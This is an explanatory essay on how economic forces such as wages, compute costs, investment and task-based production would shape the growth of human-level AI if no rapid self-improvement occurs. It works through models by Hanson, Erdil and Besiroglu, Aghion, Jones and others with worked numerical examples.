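# How economic forces would shape the growth of human-level AI if it does not rapidly improve itself

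## The question, its main assumption and the economic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Much of the writing about it concerns a runaway, in which AI takes over AI research, each system builds a better successor, and machines soon far exceed human ability. The economic question assumes that no runaway happens. AI reaches human level at most work and helps with AI research, but not enough to set off a self-sustaining acceleration. The question is what then determines how much AI people build, how cheap it becomes and how capable it gets.

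If human-level AI does not rapidly improve itself, its growth would depend mostly on the same economic forces that govern other industries. Employers would compare wages with the cost of machine labour, meaning work by AI systems or robots that a person could otherwise do. Machine labour runs on compute (computing capacity, counted in chips or in operations), which someone has to build and pay for. There would also be some work that machines can't do for a while, which would limit the value of the work they can do.

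### More copies, cheaper copies, abler systems

AI "growth" can mean any of three changes, which have different causes. Once developers have trained a system, they can run many copies of it, which is called inference. Buying more chips lets them run more copies, while better software or better chips make each copy cheaper to run. A new system may also be more capable and do work its predecessor could not do at any price.

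The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes the amount of AI labour from the intelligence of each AI copy. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he defines the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns compute into work. A data centre that can run 100,000 copies could run 200,000 if it doubled its chips or halved the compute each copy needs, but neither change would make any copy more intelligent. Ord therefore calls a very fast rise in efficiency a "labour explosion", and he points out that recent models of runaway AI often include efficiency but not the growth of intelligence itself.

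A count of AI workers can also include their ability, converted into an equivalent number of copies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count effective AI researchers as K × C^γ, where K is the quantity of inference compute, C is capability and γ sets how much weight capability gets relative to compute. If γ were 0.25, a sixteenfold rise in capability would count as much as doubling the number of copies. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because extra copies of a weaker system do not help with work it cannot do at all.

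### From Good's argument to the economists' reply

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument does not justify "unquestionably", because it does not establish how much better each new machine would be or how hard the next improvement would be.

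In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement in intelligence as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, effort rises once AI reaches human level, because it attracts money and attention. Effort rises faster after a "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so he thought AI was more likely to go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years than over decades.

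The summary's author was not convinced, mainly because crossover might be a long way off, and gave an example of a feedback loop with almost no effect. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so it makes its next improvement about 0.05% faster.

Economists responded by examining how hard it is to make further gains in capability. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the simplest version of this response in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, where a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability it already has. If each gain is sufficiently harder to achieve than the last, growth decays toward zero. If returns are increasing, capability approaches infinity in finite time. Aghion, Jones and Jones add a separate obstacle in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic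 Growth*. A research step that is essential and hard to improve can hold back the whole process, however well machines do the other steps.

### The assumption

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that one could in principle measure. They describe the state of AI software by its algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

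An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. The one that matters here is the *total elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to the level of algorithms*. If algorithms are 1% better, by how many per cent does the next year's gain rise, with human researchers, compute and other outside inputs fixed? (The gain here is an absolute amount, not a growth rate.)

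Algorithmic progress affects later progress through two loops. Past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Elasticities multiply along a loop and add up across loops. For example, suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the yearly gain by 0.4%. Suppose it also raises AI capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the yearly gain by 0.15%. The loop through AI then contributes 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, for a total elasticity of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

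The main assumption is that this total stays below 1. To see what hangs on the number, take algorithms that start out improving by 10% a year and let no outside input grow:

| Total elasticity | Growth rate at the start, after one fourfold gain, after two | Years taken by the first, second and third fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 20, 40, 80 |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 14, 14, 14 |
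| 1.5 | 10%, 20%, 40% | 10, 5, 2.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, algorithms that are four times better double the yearly gain. Because the base is four times as large, the growth rate halves. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the gain quadruples too, so the growth rate stays constant. At 1.5, the gain rises eightfold and the growth rate doubles, so each further fourfold improvement takes half as long as the one before. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration because it doesn't need growth in any outside input.

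Mathematically, the bottom row reaches infinity in year 20, but Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, a developer has to train and test each new system before it can help build the next. If that process always takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any date.

"No strong feedback", then, means the top row of the table. It does not mean no feedback, and still less does it mean no progress. Even with every outside input frozen, algorithms in the top row are 64 times better after 140 years. Outside inputs are not frozen in practice, and when they grow, the long-run growth rate of algorithms is

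(elasticity of the yearly gain to outside inputs × growth rate of those inputs) ÷ (1 − total elasticity).

Suppose inputs grow by 10% a year and the elasticity to them is 0.5. If the total elasticity is also 0.5, algorithms improve by 10% a year for as long as the inputs keep growing. If help from AI raises the total to 0.75, they improve by 20% a year. AI has then doubled the pace of its own progress without causing runaway growth. That pace still depends on somebody paying for more researchers and chips every year, so under this assumption the question becomes an economic one.

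A total elasticity below 1 describes the pace of algorithmic research and is compatible with a world full of cheap human-level machines. It does not imply the "intelligence fizzle" that Yudkowsky (2013) sketched in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which engineers can build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and people remain cheaper to employ. Total elasticity also differs from the dividing number Yudkowsky used, the multiplication factor k of a nuclear pile. When k is below 1, the neutron count levels off, whereas algorithms with a total elasticity below 1 keep improving. Yudkowsky's "intelligence combustion" scenario is closer to the economic question. In it, machines take over cognitive work bit by bit and the whole economy gradually grows faster, a view he attributes to the economist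 Robin Hanson.

The elasticity can also change over time. If training a system takes two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them, it may quickly shrink that one to almost nothing. Total compute would then fall only from 100 to about 50 before the spurt ended. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind. They also think it plausible that a feedback loop could accelerate "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code, where a computer can check the answer, while the "broad" abilities that most jobs need lag behind. Much of the economic question would therefore remain if the assumption failed only briefly or only for narrow abilities. Their rough calibration suggests that the assumption holds now, with feedback below the threshold but rising.

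### Economic feedback

The assumption limits what may be called intelligence feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as AI systems enlarging the effective research workforce, which in turn builds better AI systems. In economic feedback, AI raises output, part of the output pays for more compute, and the compute trains and runs more AI. The assumption does not weaken this second loop, because it holds compute fixed. "Output" here can mean a country's GDP or just one AI firm's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop through a firm's revenue is clearly operating already.

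Economic feedback can even cause an acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that adds the strengths of the two kinds of loop, and growth again accelerates if the total exceeds 1. In the invented example above, intelligence feedback contributes 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Suppose that training compute raises capability as much as better algorithms do, that the yearly gain has an elasticity of 0.6 to research compute, and that investment rises in step with output. If a 1% gain in capability raises output by 0.1%, the economic loops add 0.4, so the total is 0.9 and growth fades. If it raises output by 0.2%, they add 0.8, so the total is 1.3 and growth accelerates, even though AI is no better at AI research than before.

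Davidson and colleagues put the threshold for explosive growth at the point where a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This threshold does not determine how fast the growth happens. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect the larger ones to be slow. A chip factory does take longer to build than software.

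### The economic terms, with one small example

An office that settles insurance claims might use machine labour to review the files and people to visit the damaged houses. A *production function* is the rule that gives the output, here settled claims, for every combination of inputs.

If each claim needs exactly one review and one visit, then 1,000 reviews and 50 visits yield 50 claims. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Here, one more visit adds a claim, but one more review adds nothing because there are already more reviews than visits. In a competitive market, an input earns about the value of its marginal product, since no office will pay more for a visit than it brings in, and rival offices bid the price up to about that level. The machines in this office would therefore earn close to nothing, even though they are busy.

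Few workplaces are so rigid. Photographs can stand in for some visits, and a careful visit can save some desk work. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this flexibility: when machine labour gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, it is the percentage by which firms raise the amount of machine labour they use per worker. In the rigid office it is zero. The *labour share* is the part of income that goes to human workers, and the two are closely linked. Suppose machines and people start out earning half the income each, and machine labour then increases a hundredfold while the number of people stays the same. With the standard production function that keeps the elasticity constant, the results are:

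| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as high | 99% | 3.9 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 50% | 10 times as high |
| 2 | 30 times as high | 9% | 5.5 times as high |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never quite doubles, however many machines are added. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function, because the scarcest part limits the whole. A task that holds back total output is a bottleneck task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix arithmetic, which computers do very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

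The table also shows that the labour share and pay can move in opposite directions. At an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls from half to 9%, but each worker earns over five times as much because plentiful machines make people's contribution more valuable. This may not hold if a machine does exactly what a person does and costs less, because the machine's price then puts downward pressure on the person's wage.

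The last distinction concerns where better technology comes from. In an *exogenous* growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever anyone does, so the office's software might get 2% better every year. In an *endogenous* growth model, the rate depends on activity inside the model, so the office can move staff from claims to programming and get better software sooner. A common hybrid is the *semi-endogenous* model, in which research produces the improvements but ideas get harder to find. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) includes a semi-endogenous case in which long-run growth comes from a growing population, while saving more or doing more research mainly changes the level that the economy reaches. An exogenous model excludes intelligence feedback from the start, but whether an endogenous model satisfies the assumption depends on its elasticities.

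### The kinds of evidence

Growth models show what would happen to output and wages if machine labour kept getting cheaper. They show which way each would move and under what conditions, but they need numerical values to give dates. Models that divide the economy into tasks show how much the work still done by humans can hold back the rest of the economy. Simulations fit such models to economic data to project a year-by-year path, whose accuracy is limited by how well the model fits.

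Records of what has already happened provide a check on the theory. Prices show which jobs a machine already does at a lower cost than a person, and investment figures show who is paying for more AI and how quickly that spending can produce more chips, buildings and power. Experiments and field studies test whether AI can replace people in particular kinds of work. Testing whether the main assumption holds, and for how long, requires measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Forecasts, bets and market prices record what people expect to happen, in some cases with their own money at stake.

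## Growth models in which machine labour gets cheaper

Economists still borrow parts of Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he announced in draft in 1998. In its main model, general technology and computers improve at fixed, exogenous rates, so machine intelligence does not speed up technological progress. Even so, in Hanson's main example, world output goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months.

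### When a machine worker pays

Hanson starts from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more labour raises output by a%. If each input earns its marginal product, the exponents are also the shares of output that go to labour, other capital and computers. More computers make each worker more productive, so wages rise as computers spread.

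In the model, total labour, L, is the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers, and a machine worker does exactly what a person does. A unit of computing costs the same whether its owner uses it as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker.

Whether anyone builds machine workers depends on an investment rule. The owner of a computer gives up interest on the purchase price, and also loses money as newer computers get cheaper. Investors therefore buy only if the computer earns at least

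(interest rate − growth rate of computer prices) × price

each year. Computer prices are falling, so their growth rate is negative and subtracting it raises the bar. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year. At an interest rate of 7%, a $100,000 machine must earn about $41,700 a year, whereas $7,000 would be enough if prices were constant. A buyer who waits a year gets the same machine for $71,000, so buying now has to be worth a lot.

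Suppose people earn $60,000 a year. If the price of a machine worker halves every two years, investors start building them when one costs about $144,000. If the price were constant, they would start at $857,000. Fast progress in computers therefore makes buyers wait for a lower price, but it also brings low prices much sooner.

Until that point there are no machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Suppose a machine worker would at first have to earn 100 times the human wage to be worth building. In Hanson's example, wages rise by 2.8% a year while the required earnings fall by 34.7%, so the gap closes in about 12 years. With constant computer prices, only rising wages would close the gap, which would take about 340 years.

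If machines can do all human work at some cost, and wages keep rising, the machines will eventually become profitable even if they never get cheaper. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) makes this point, drawing partly on Hanson.

### Why wages then follow the price of computers

Once investors are building both ordinary computers and machine workers, the two must be equally profitable, or all the money would go into the more profitable one. A machine worker earns the wage, so the wage must equal the earnings required by the investment rule. Those earnings are a fixed multiple of the price of computers as long as the interest rate and the rate of price decline are steady. When the price of computers halves, the wages of machines and people halve too.

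If wages stayed at $60,000 while the price of a machine worker dropped to $70,000, each machine would earn about twice what investors require. Investors would build more machines until the extra labour pushed down the marginal product of labour. In Hanson's example, the number of machine workers eventually doubles about every ten months.

Later models with perfect substitution reach similar results. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), adding AI capital lowers both its own earnings and the wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages converge to what the compute needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. These results don't determine people's incomes, since those who own a constant fraction of the capital could get much richer while wages collapse.

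### Hanson's growth example

Output grows at the growth rate of technology plus each input's own growth rate times its exponent. With a steady interest rate, other capital grows as fast as output. Computers grow faster than that, because each one gets cheaper and so needs to earn less. Their growth rate is that of output minus the (negative) growth rate of their price. Solving for output gives

growth = (gA + a·gH − c·gP) / (1 − b − c)

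where gA, gH and gP are the growth rates of technology, human population and computer prices.

Machine workers change only the shares in this formula. Investors can now build labour in the same way as computers, so labour's exponent moves from a to c. Hanson sets b at 0.5, technology growth at 1% and population growth at 1.5%, with computer prices halving every two years. Before machine workers, a is 0.25 and c is 0.02:

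(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year.

Afterwards a is zero and c is 0.27:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23 = 45% a year.

These are continuous rates, so at 45% the economy is actually 57% larger after a year. Changing only the path of computer prices shows where the acceleration comes from:

| Computer prices | Growth before machine workers | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every two years | 4.3% | 45% |
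| Halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If the price of machine labour stays constant, machines that can do every human job raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. The falling price accounts for nearly all of the increase in growth in this example.

But that conclusion depends on the denominator. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. One can read the remaining 0.23 as the share of inputs that can't be increased, such as land. He chose it to be cautious, and the growth rate is extremely sensitive to it. If all three exponents are a fifth higher, the doubling time drops from 18 months to less than six.

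Trammell and Korinek model land in the same way but set its share of income at 5%, since natural resources currently earn less than that. If computer prices stay constant, dividing Hanson's 1% technology growth by this share gives output growth of 20% a year. So very fast growth requires falling computer prices only if fixed inputs earn as large a share of income as Hanson assumed.

The wage result is also less general than it looks. Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), compares the arrival of human-equivalent robots to a rise in population. If doubling both workers and equipment doubles output, each worker is worth as much as before, and a cheap robot does not lower anyone's wage. He finds two main ways for full automation to lower wages, both of which are present in Hanson's model. One is crowding, where adding workers leaves each with less land or other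 natural resources to work with. The other is faster progress in the machines that replace people than in the equipment that helps them.

How far wages fall also depends on the interest rate. In a version of Trammell and Korinek's model without fixed inputs, wage growth equals the growth rate of general technology minus the equipment share times the rate at which robots improve. With an equipment share of a third and Hanson's rates of progress, wages fall by about 11% a year, compared with 35% in Hanson's model. They fall more slowly because the return on capital keeps rising in Trammell and Korinek's model, which supports the earnings of both robots and people. Hanson says his result would not hold if interest rates rose very rapidly.

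### Jobs kept for people, and gradual automation

Hanson also considers a version in which humans keep some jobs because people may want certain services from a person, perhaps for status. If those jobs account for 5% of output, the economy grows about 31% a year and doubles every 27 months rather than every 18.

The effect on wages is far larger. Human workers now receive a constant share of a rapidly growing output, so their wages rise by almost 30% a year, whereas without the reserved jobs they halve every two years. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how people spend a twentieth of their money, which growth theory does not predict. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as work for which buyers may still want a human.

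In the basic model, machines also become able to do every job at the same moment. Hanson replaces this with a range of job types in which people's advantage over machines varies. Machines first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then take more as computers get cheaper.

He calculates that the border would take just under four years to move from 25% of job types to 75%, if output per person grows by 22% a year, computer prices fall by 35% a year, and people's advantage is three times as large at the 75% border as at the 25% border. For the border to move that far, the ratio of output per person to what a computer must earn has to rise ninefold. A factor of three offsets people's larger advantage. The other factor of three is needed because people are crowded into a third as many job types, which lowers their wages relative to output, so machines have to be cheaper still to undercut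 them.

So gradual automation does not have to be slow, although the four-year figure depends on the factor of three, which Hanson picked for illustration. He finds that wages eventually fall in this version too, nearly as fast as computer prices, unless people's advantage in the last jobs is unlimited. These results hold when the model separates hardware from software and education from other capital.

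### Learning by doing

All of this keeps the rates of technical progress fixed. In one variant Hanson lets them respond to the economy. Technology improves with all the output the economy has ever produced, and computer prices fall with all the computing it has ever used. Steady growth is then

a·gH / (1 − b − φ − c/(1 − ψ))

where φ and ψ measure how strongly experience improves technology and cheapens computers. Hanson picks values, about 0.23 and 0.89, that reproduce the familiar economy with its doubling time of 16 years.

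If machines take over a little human work, so that the human share falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and the computer share rises by the same amount, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. (The rounded parameters give about 15 months; Hanson's figure of 13 requires more decimal places.) With fixed rates of progress, the same change would shorten it only to 14 years. At a human share of 0.24, the denominator turns negative and growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

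This feedback is economic, so the assumption of weak intelligence feedback does not rule it out. AI does no research in this variant. As the economy produces more output and more computers, it gains experience that makes the next computers cheaper. Runaway growth could therefore occur even if the assumption held completely.

The mechanism is more believable than the tiny threshold. Hanson credits all technical progress to experience, which turns a contribution of 0.4% a year from population growth into 4.3% growth of output, so his economy starts out close to runaway growth. If experience accounted for only half of the progress in technology and computer prices, and the other half had outside causes, steady growth would last until the human share fell to about 6%, when machines would have taken over more than three-quarters of the share that people start with. Hanson treated the variant based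 on experience as a demonstration and used fixed rates for his main estimates.

### Machine workers that pay for more machine workers

Machine labour can also multiply when its price does not fall, if it earns enough to pay for more of itself. The number of machine workers grows each year by

(share of earnings reinvested × yearly earnings ÷ cost of building one) − share that wears out.

Suppose each machine worker earns $60,000 a year after running costs, its owners reinvest 30% of that in new machines, and 20% of the machines wear out every year. The stock of machines then grows only if a new one costs less than $90,000. At $100,000, reinvestment adds 18% a year and wear removes 20%, so the stock shrinks by 2% a year. At $30,000, reinvestment adds 60%, so the stock grows by 40% a year.

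A modest difference in cost can thus decide whether a population of machines shrinks or grows rapidly. A machine that costs $30,000 to build and earns $60,000 a year pays for itself in six months, so outside investors would put in money and the stock of machines would at first grow much faster than 40%. Earnings per machine would then fall, unless the economy also supplied enough offices, factories and equipment for all the new workers.

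Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include that other capital. In their model labour, human or digital, has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital has 0.3. There are no fixed inputs, technology does not improve and hardware prices stay constant. The economy saves part of its output and divides it between digital workers and other capital in the way that maximises growth. They fit the level of technology to US figures for output, employment and capital. Output then grows by at least 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if

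cost of a digital worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000.

At a saving rate of 20%, a digital worker can cost at most about $15,000. This limit rises to about $27,000 at a saving rate of 30% and about $40,000 at 40%. It is proportional to the saving rate raised to the power of 10/7, because cheaper digital workers do not make other capital any cheaper. For the same reason, halving the cost of digital workers raises growth by only about 60%.

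To estimate the cost of a machine worker, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and assume that AI software gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. At 2023 chip prices, this gives $15,000 per worker, right at the threshold for a 20% saving rate. With a higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second, the cost is ten times as high and growth is only about 6%.

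The $15,000 is the cost of a year's work, but the model requires the cost of building a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu count $30,000 for a chip and another $30,000 for electricity over three years, and at the utilisation they assume, one chip does the work of 1.6 brains. That comes to $12,500 for each year of work, but $37,500 for a worker that lasts three years. At $37,500 and a saving rate of 20%, the model gives growth of 16% a year before accounting for depreciation.

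The model leaves out wear, which matters a great deal for chips that last three years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that losing 30% of the stock every year would double the required saving rate to 40%, even at a cost of $15,000. These corrections delay the result more than they refute it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years for hardware prices, and at that pace $37,500 falls to $15,000 in a little over three years. Their figure also excludes robot bodies, which would add to the cost. The actual cost of machine labour has to come from price records, which can then be compared with the number the model gives.

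### Byrnes's trilemma

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the price of a digital worker as given, though a boom in machine labour would surely change it. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks whether the price of AGI would rise or fall. He uses "AGI" to mean a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do whatever ambitious adults can do, including starting companies.

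Two well-tested economic principles lead to opposite predictions about the price of AGI labour. When the number of workers grows, people find new productive things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. If this holds for AGI, its labour will stay expensive however much of it there is, and human workers will keep well-paid jobs. But when demand for a manufactured product grows, manufacturers expand and learn, and the product gets cheaper. If AGI follows this pattern, its labour will become cheap, and people who compete with it may not earn enough to eat.

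Byrnes leaves open whether the price of machine labour will be high or low. When it is high, manufacturing more AGI is hugely profitable, and when it is low, so is finding new uses for it. Supply and demand therefore both keep growing, and the price at any moment depends on which is growing faster. In either case the quantity of machine labour explodes, and he concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. This contradicts a third principle, that economies never grow that fast. The three principles form a trilemma because one can't believe them all at once.

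The argument does expose a common inconsistency. Someone who expects wages to hold up because there is always more work to do, and also expects AI to become as cheap as other electronics, ought to explain why growth would stay normal. The argument is weaker as a derivation of explosive growth, because the first two principles describe the long run and contain no rates, so the 100% does not follow from them. Hanson's model has cheaper machines, endless new uses for them and steady growth of 4% to 45%, depending on how fast prices fall. His model also contradicts the first principle, because it includes a fixed input that makes each additional worker worth less.

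One of Byrnes's readers asked what unit the "high" and "low" prices are in. A chip can be expensive relative to the work it does and still be a tiny fraction of a huge economy. Byrnes told another reader that the price of the package cannot be both sustainably high and sustainably low, which is true in any single unit. The price that matters for human workers is the one measured in food and housing, and neither principle implies what that will be.

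### Delays, scarce inputs and missing buyers

These models show only what follows from their assumptions. If machine workers fully replace people, and investors can buy as many as they like at a known price, ordinary economics implies growth of tens of per cent a year without an intelligence explosion. The models contain no evidence that such machines will exist, or that anyone could build and install them fast enough to produce that growth.

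In Hanson's model, machines are ready to work as soon as someone pays for them, and they never wear out. Erdil and Besiroglu test what happens when investment responds to savings with a lag. If the lag equals one divided by the growth rate without delays, growth falls to about 62% of that rate. An economy that would otherwise grow 30% a year would have a lag of about three years and grow at 18.5%. They consider this a minor correction compared with their other uncertainties, which is fair, but it takes an economy at the 30% threshold well below it. The fastest growth they cite is China's, at around 10% a year over long periods and 15% at its peak.

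The required investment is also very large. Hanson's interest rate is constant only while growth is constant, and with his example preferences, it rises by one percentage point for each point of growth. If the interest rate rises from 7% to 48%, the numbers in his main example imply that the world reinvests about 73% of its output, compared with 33% before machine workers. If the interest rate stayed below about 33%, growth of 45% would require more investment than the economy's entire output. Owners might save that much because their returns would be very high, but Hanson's growth formula does not show how much consumption they would have to postpone.

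In Hanson's model, firms replace their staff with machines without hesitation. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might never happen if automation spreads slowly. A 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years is growth of only about 12% a year. They think a delay that long is implausible and regard 30 to 40 years as the slow end.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that built-up land could expand perhaps a hundredfold and energy use a thousandfold. If output needs land in proportion, growth of 30% a year would use up the available land in less than 18 years, so explosive growth could happen but not last. Chips and other specific inputs could run short much earlier if demand for machine labour grows faster than the capacity to make them. Erdil and Besiroglu say that they ignore the effect of such shortages on prices. People who can build AI may also be scarce. *The Economic Benefits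 and Costs of AI* (2026) treats AI as a product of human labour and finds that, while firms are adopting it, wages rise for the workers whom AI complements, partly because they are needed to build it.

Finally, growth depends on people buying the output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an economy in which most people can no longer afford what machines make, while the owners already have all they want. Firms would cut production and investment, and output would shrink even though the capacity to produce had grown. He also describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, workers save less, and the capital stock declines. The decline requires that owners do not make up for the workers' lost saving, but Trammell and Korinek note that people who live off capital currently save more than people who live off wages.

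Even if people buy what the machines produce, the growth might not appear in GDP. Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), points out that statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. If machines make 50% more of a product every year, but people come to spend only 2% of their money on it, it adds one percentage point to GDP growth.

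## Models of an economy made of tasks

In Hanson's basic model, a machine worker replaces a whole person. Actual machines usually take over part of a job and leave the rest to people, so their effect on output depends heavily on how much the remaining human work limits production. Economists study this with models in which production requires many different tasks, and people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper.

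### The formula, and what unlimited machine work adds

The economist Joseph Zeira began this line of work in 1998. In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues use, one unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once someone has invented a machine for the task, one unit of capital can produce it instead. With a weight for the importance of each task, total output is

Y = (α₁·Y₁^r + α₂·Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

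Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, the weights α add up to 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …)

Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. Machines then provide unlimited output in tasks that carry half the total weight. The terms for those tasks drop to zero, so total output only doubles, to 1 / 0.5 = 2. That is growth of 7.2% a year if it takes ten years, or 3.5% a year if it takes twenty. Growth then stops until something else changes.

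If the unlimited tasks have 90% of the weight, output rises tenfold, which is growth of 26% a year over ten years or 12% a year over twenty. Most of the gain comes from the last tasks to become unlimited. Raising their weight from zero to 10% adds 11% to output, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the same result in terms of something one can look up. If tasks that now account for a share s of GDP become unlimited, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)):

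| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive labour accounts for about a third of GDP, which is half of what workers earn. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 1%, and infinitely productive cognitive labour would raise it by less than a fifth.

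These are short-run figures because they assume that nothing else changes, so an office worker whose tasks are automated does not take up other work. In the example with σ at 0.5 and half the tasks unlimited, moving everyone to the other half would double output there too, so total output would quadruple rather than double. With 90% of tasks unlimited, it would rise a hundredfold rather than tenfold. In the cognitive labour example, the gain would be about 48% rather than 19% if all the office workers moved to manual work and were as good at it as existing manual workers. They would probably be less good at it, at least for the first few years, which would make the gain smaller.

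### Two centuries of automation without faster growth

Zeira's own model, which had an elasticity of 1, wrongly predicted that automation would raise both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to capital. In the model, long-run growth in output per worker is g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 3% when they do two-thirds. In the United States, both the growth rate and capital's share of income were roughly stable for most of the 20th century.

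One explanation, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead set σ below 1 and apply William Baumol's observation that when one industry's productivity rises quickly, its product gets cheaper and people spend a smaller part of their income on it. This happened to farming and then to manufacturing. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but the falling price of what the machines produce lowers it.

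In the main example, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth then settles at that fraction divided by (1 − σ). With σ at 0.5, taking over 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth. Half of this comes from removing weak links, and half from the same number of people concentrating on fewer tasks. After 300 years people do only 5% of the tasks but still earn around two-thirds of all income, because their work is the scarce part.

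That comfortable result requires society to build machines fast enough for all the tasks they take over. With σ at 0.5, capital's share of income in the long run is

(growth rate + rate at which capital wears out) / saving rate

If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital gets 35% of income when the economy grows at 2%. Its share rises to 75% at 10% growth and 100% at 15%, when labour is no longer scarce. Aghion and colleagues mention this limit only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for human-level AI. The same equations describe both the 20th century and an economy in which work hardly pays, depending on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

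### How wages can collapse before machines do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024) base their whole analysis in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* on that race. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below an automation index, which rises at a fixed pace. The tasks are very small, close to basic functions of the brain, so new occupations only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for chatbots, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging, all of which people did before. In their model, workers therefore cannot escape automation by moving to new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo proposed they could.

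A small example shows what happens to wages. Take σ = 0.5, one unit of labour and nine units of machines, and let one unit of either do one unit of work:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 67% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 10 | 1 | 10% |

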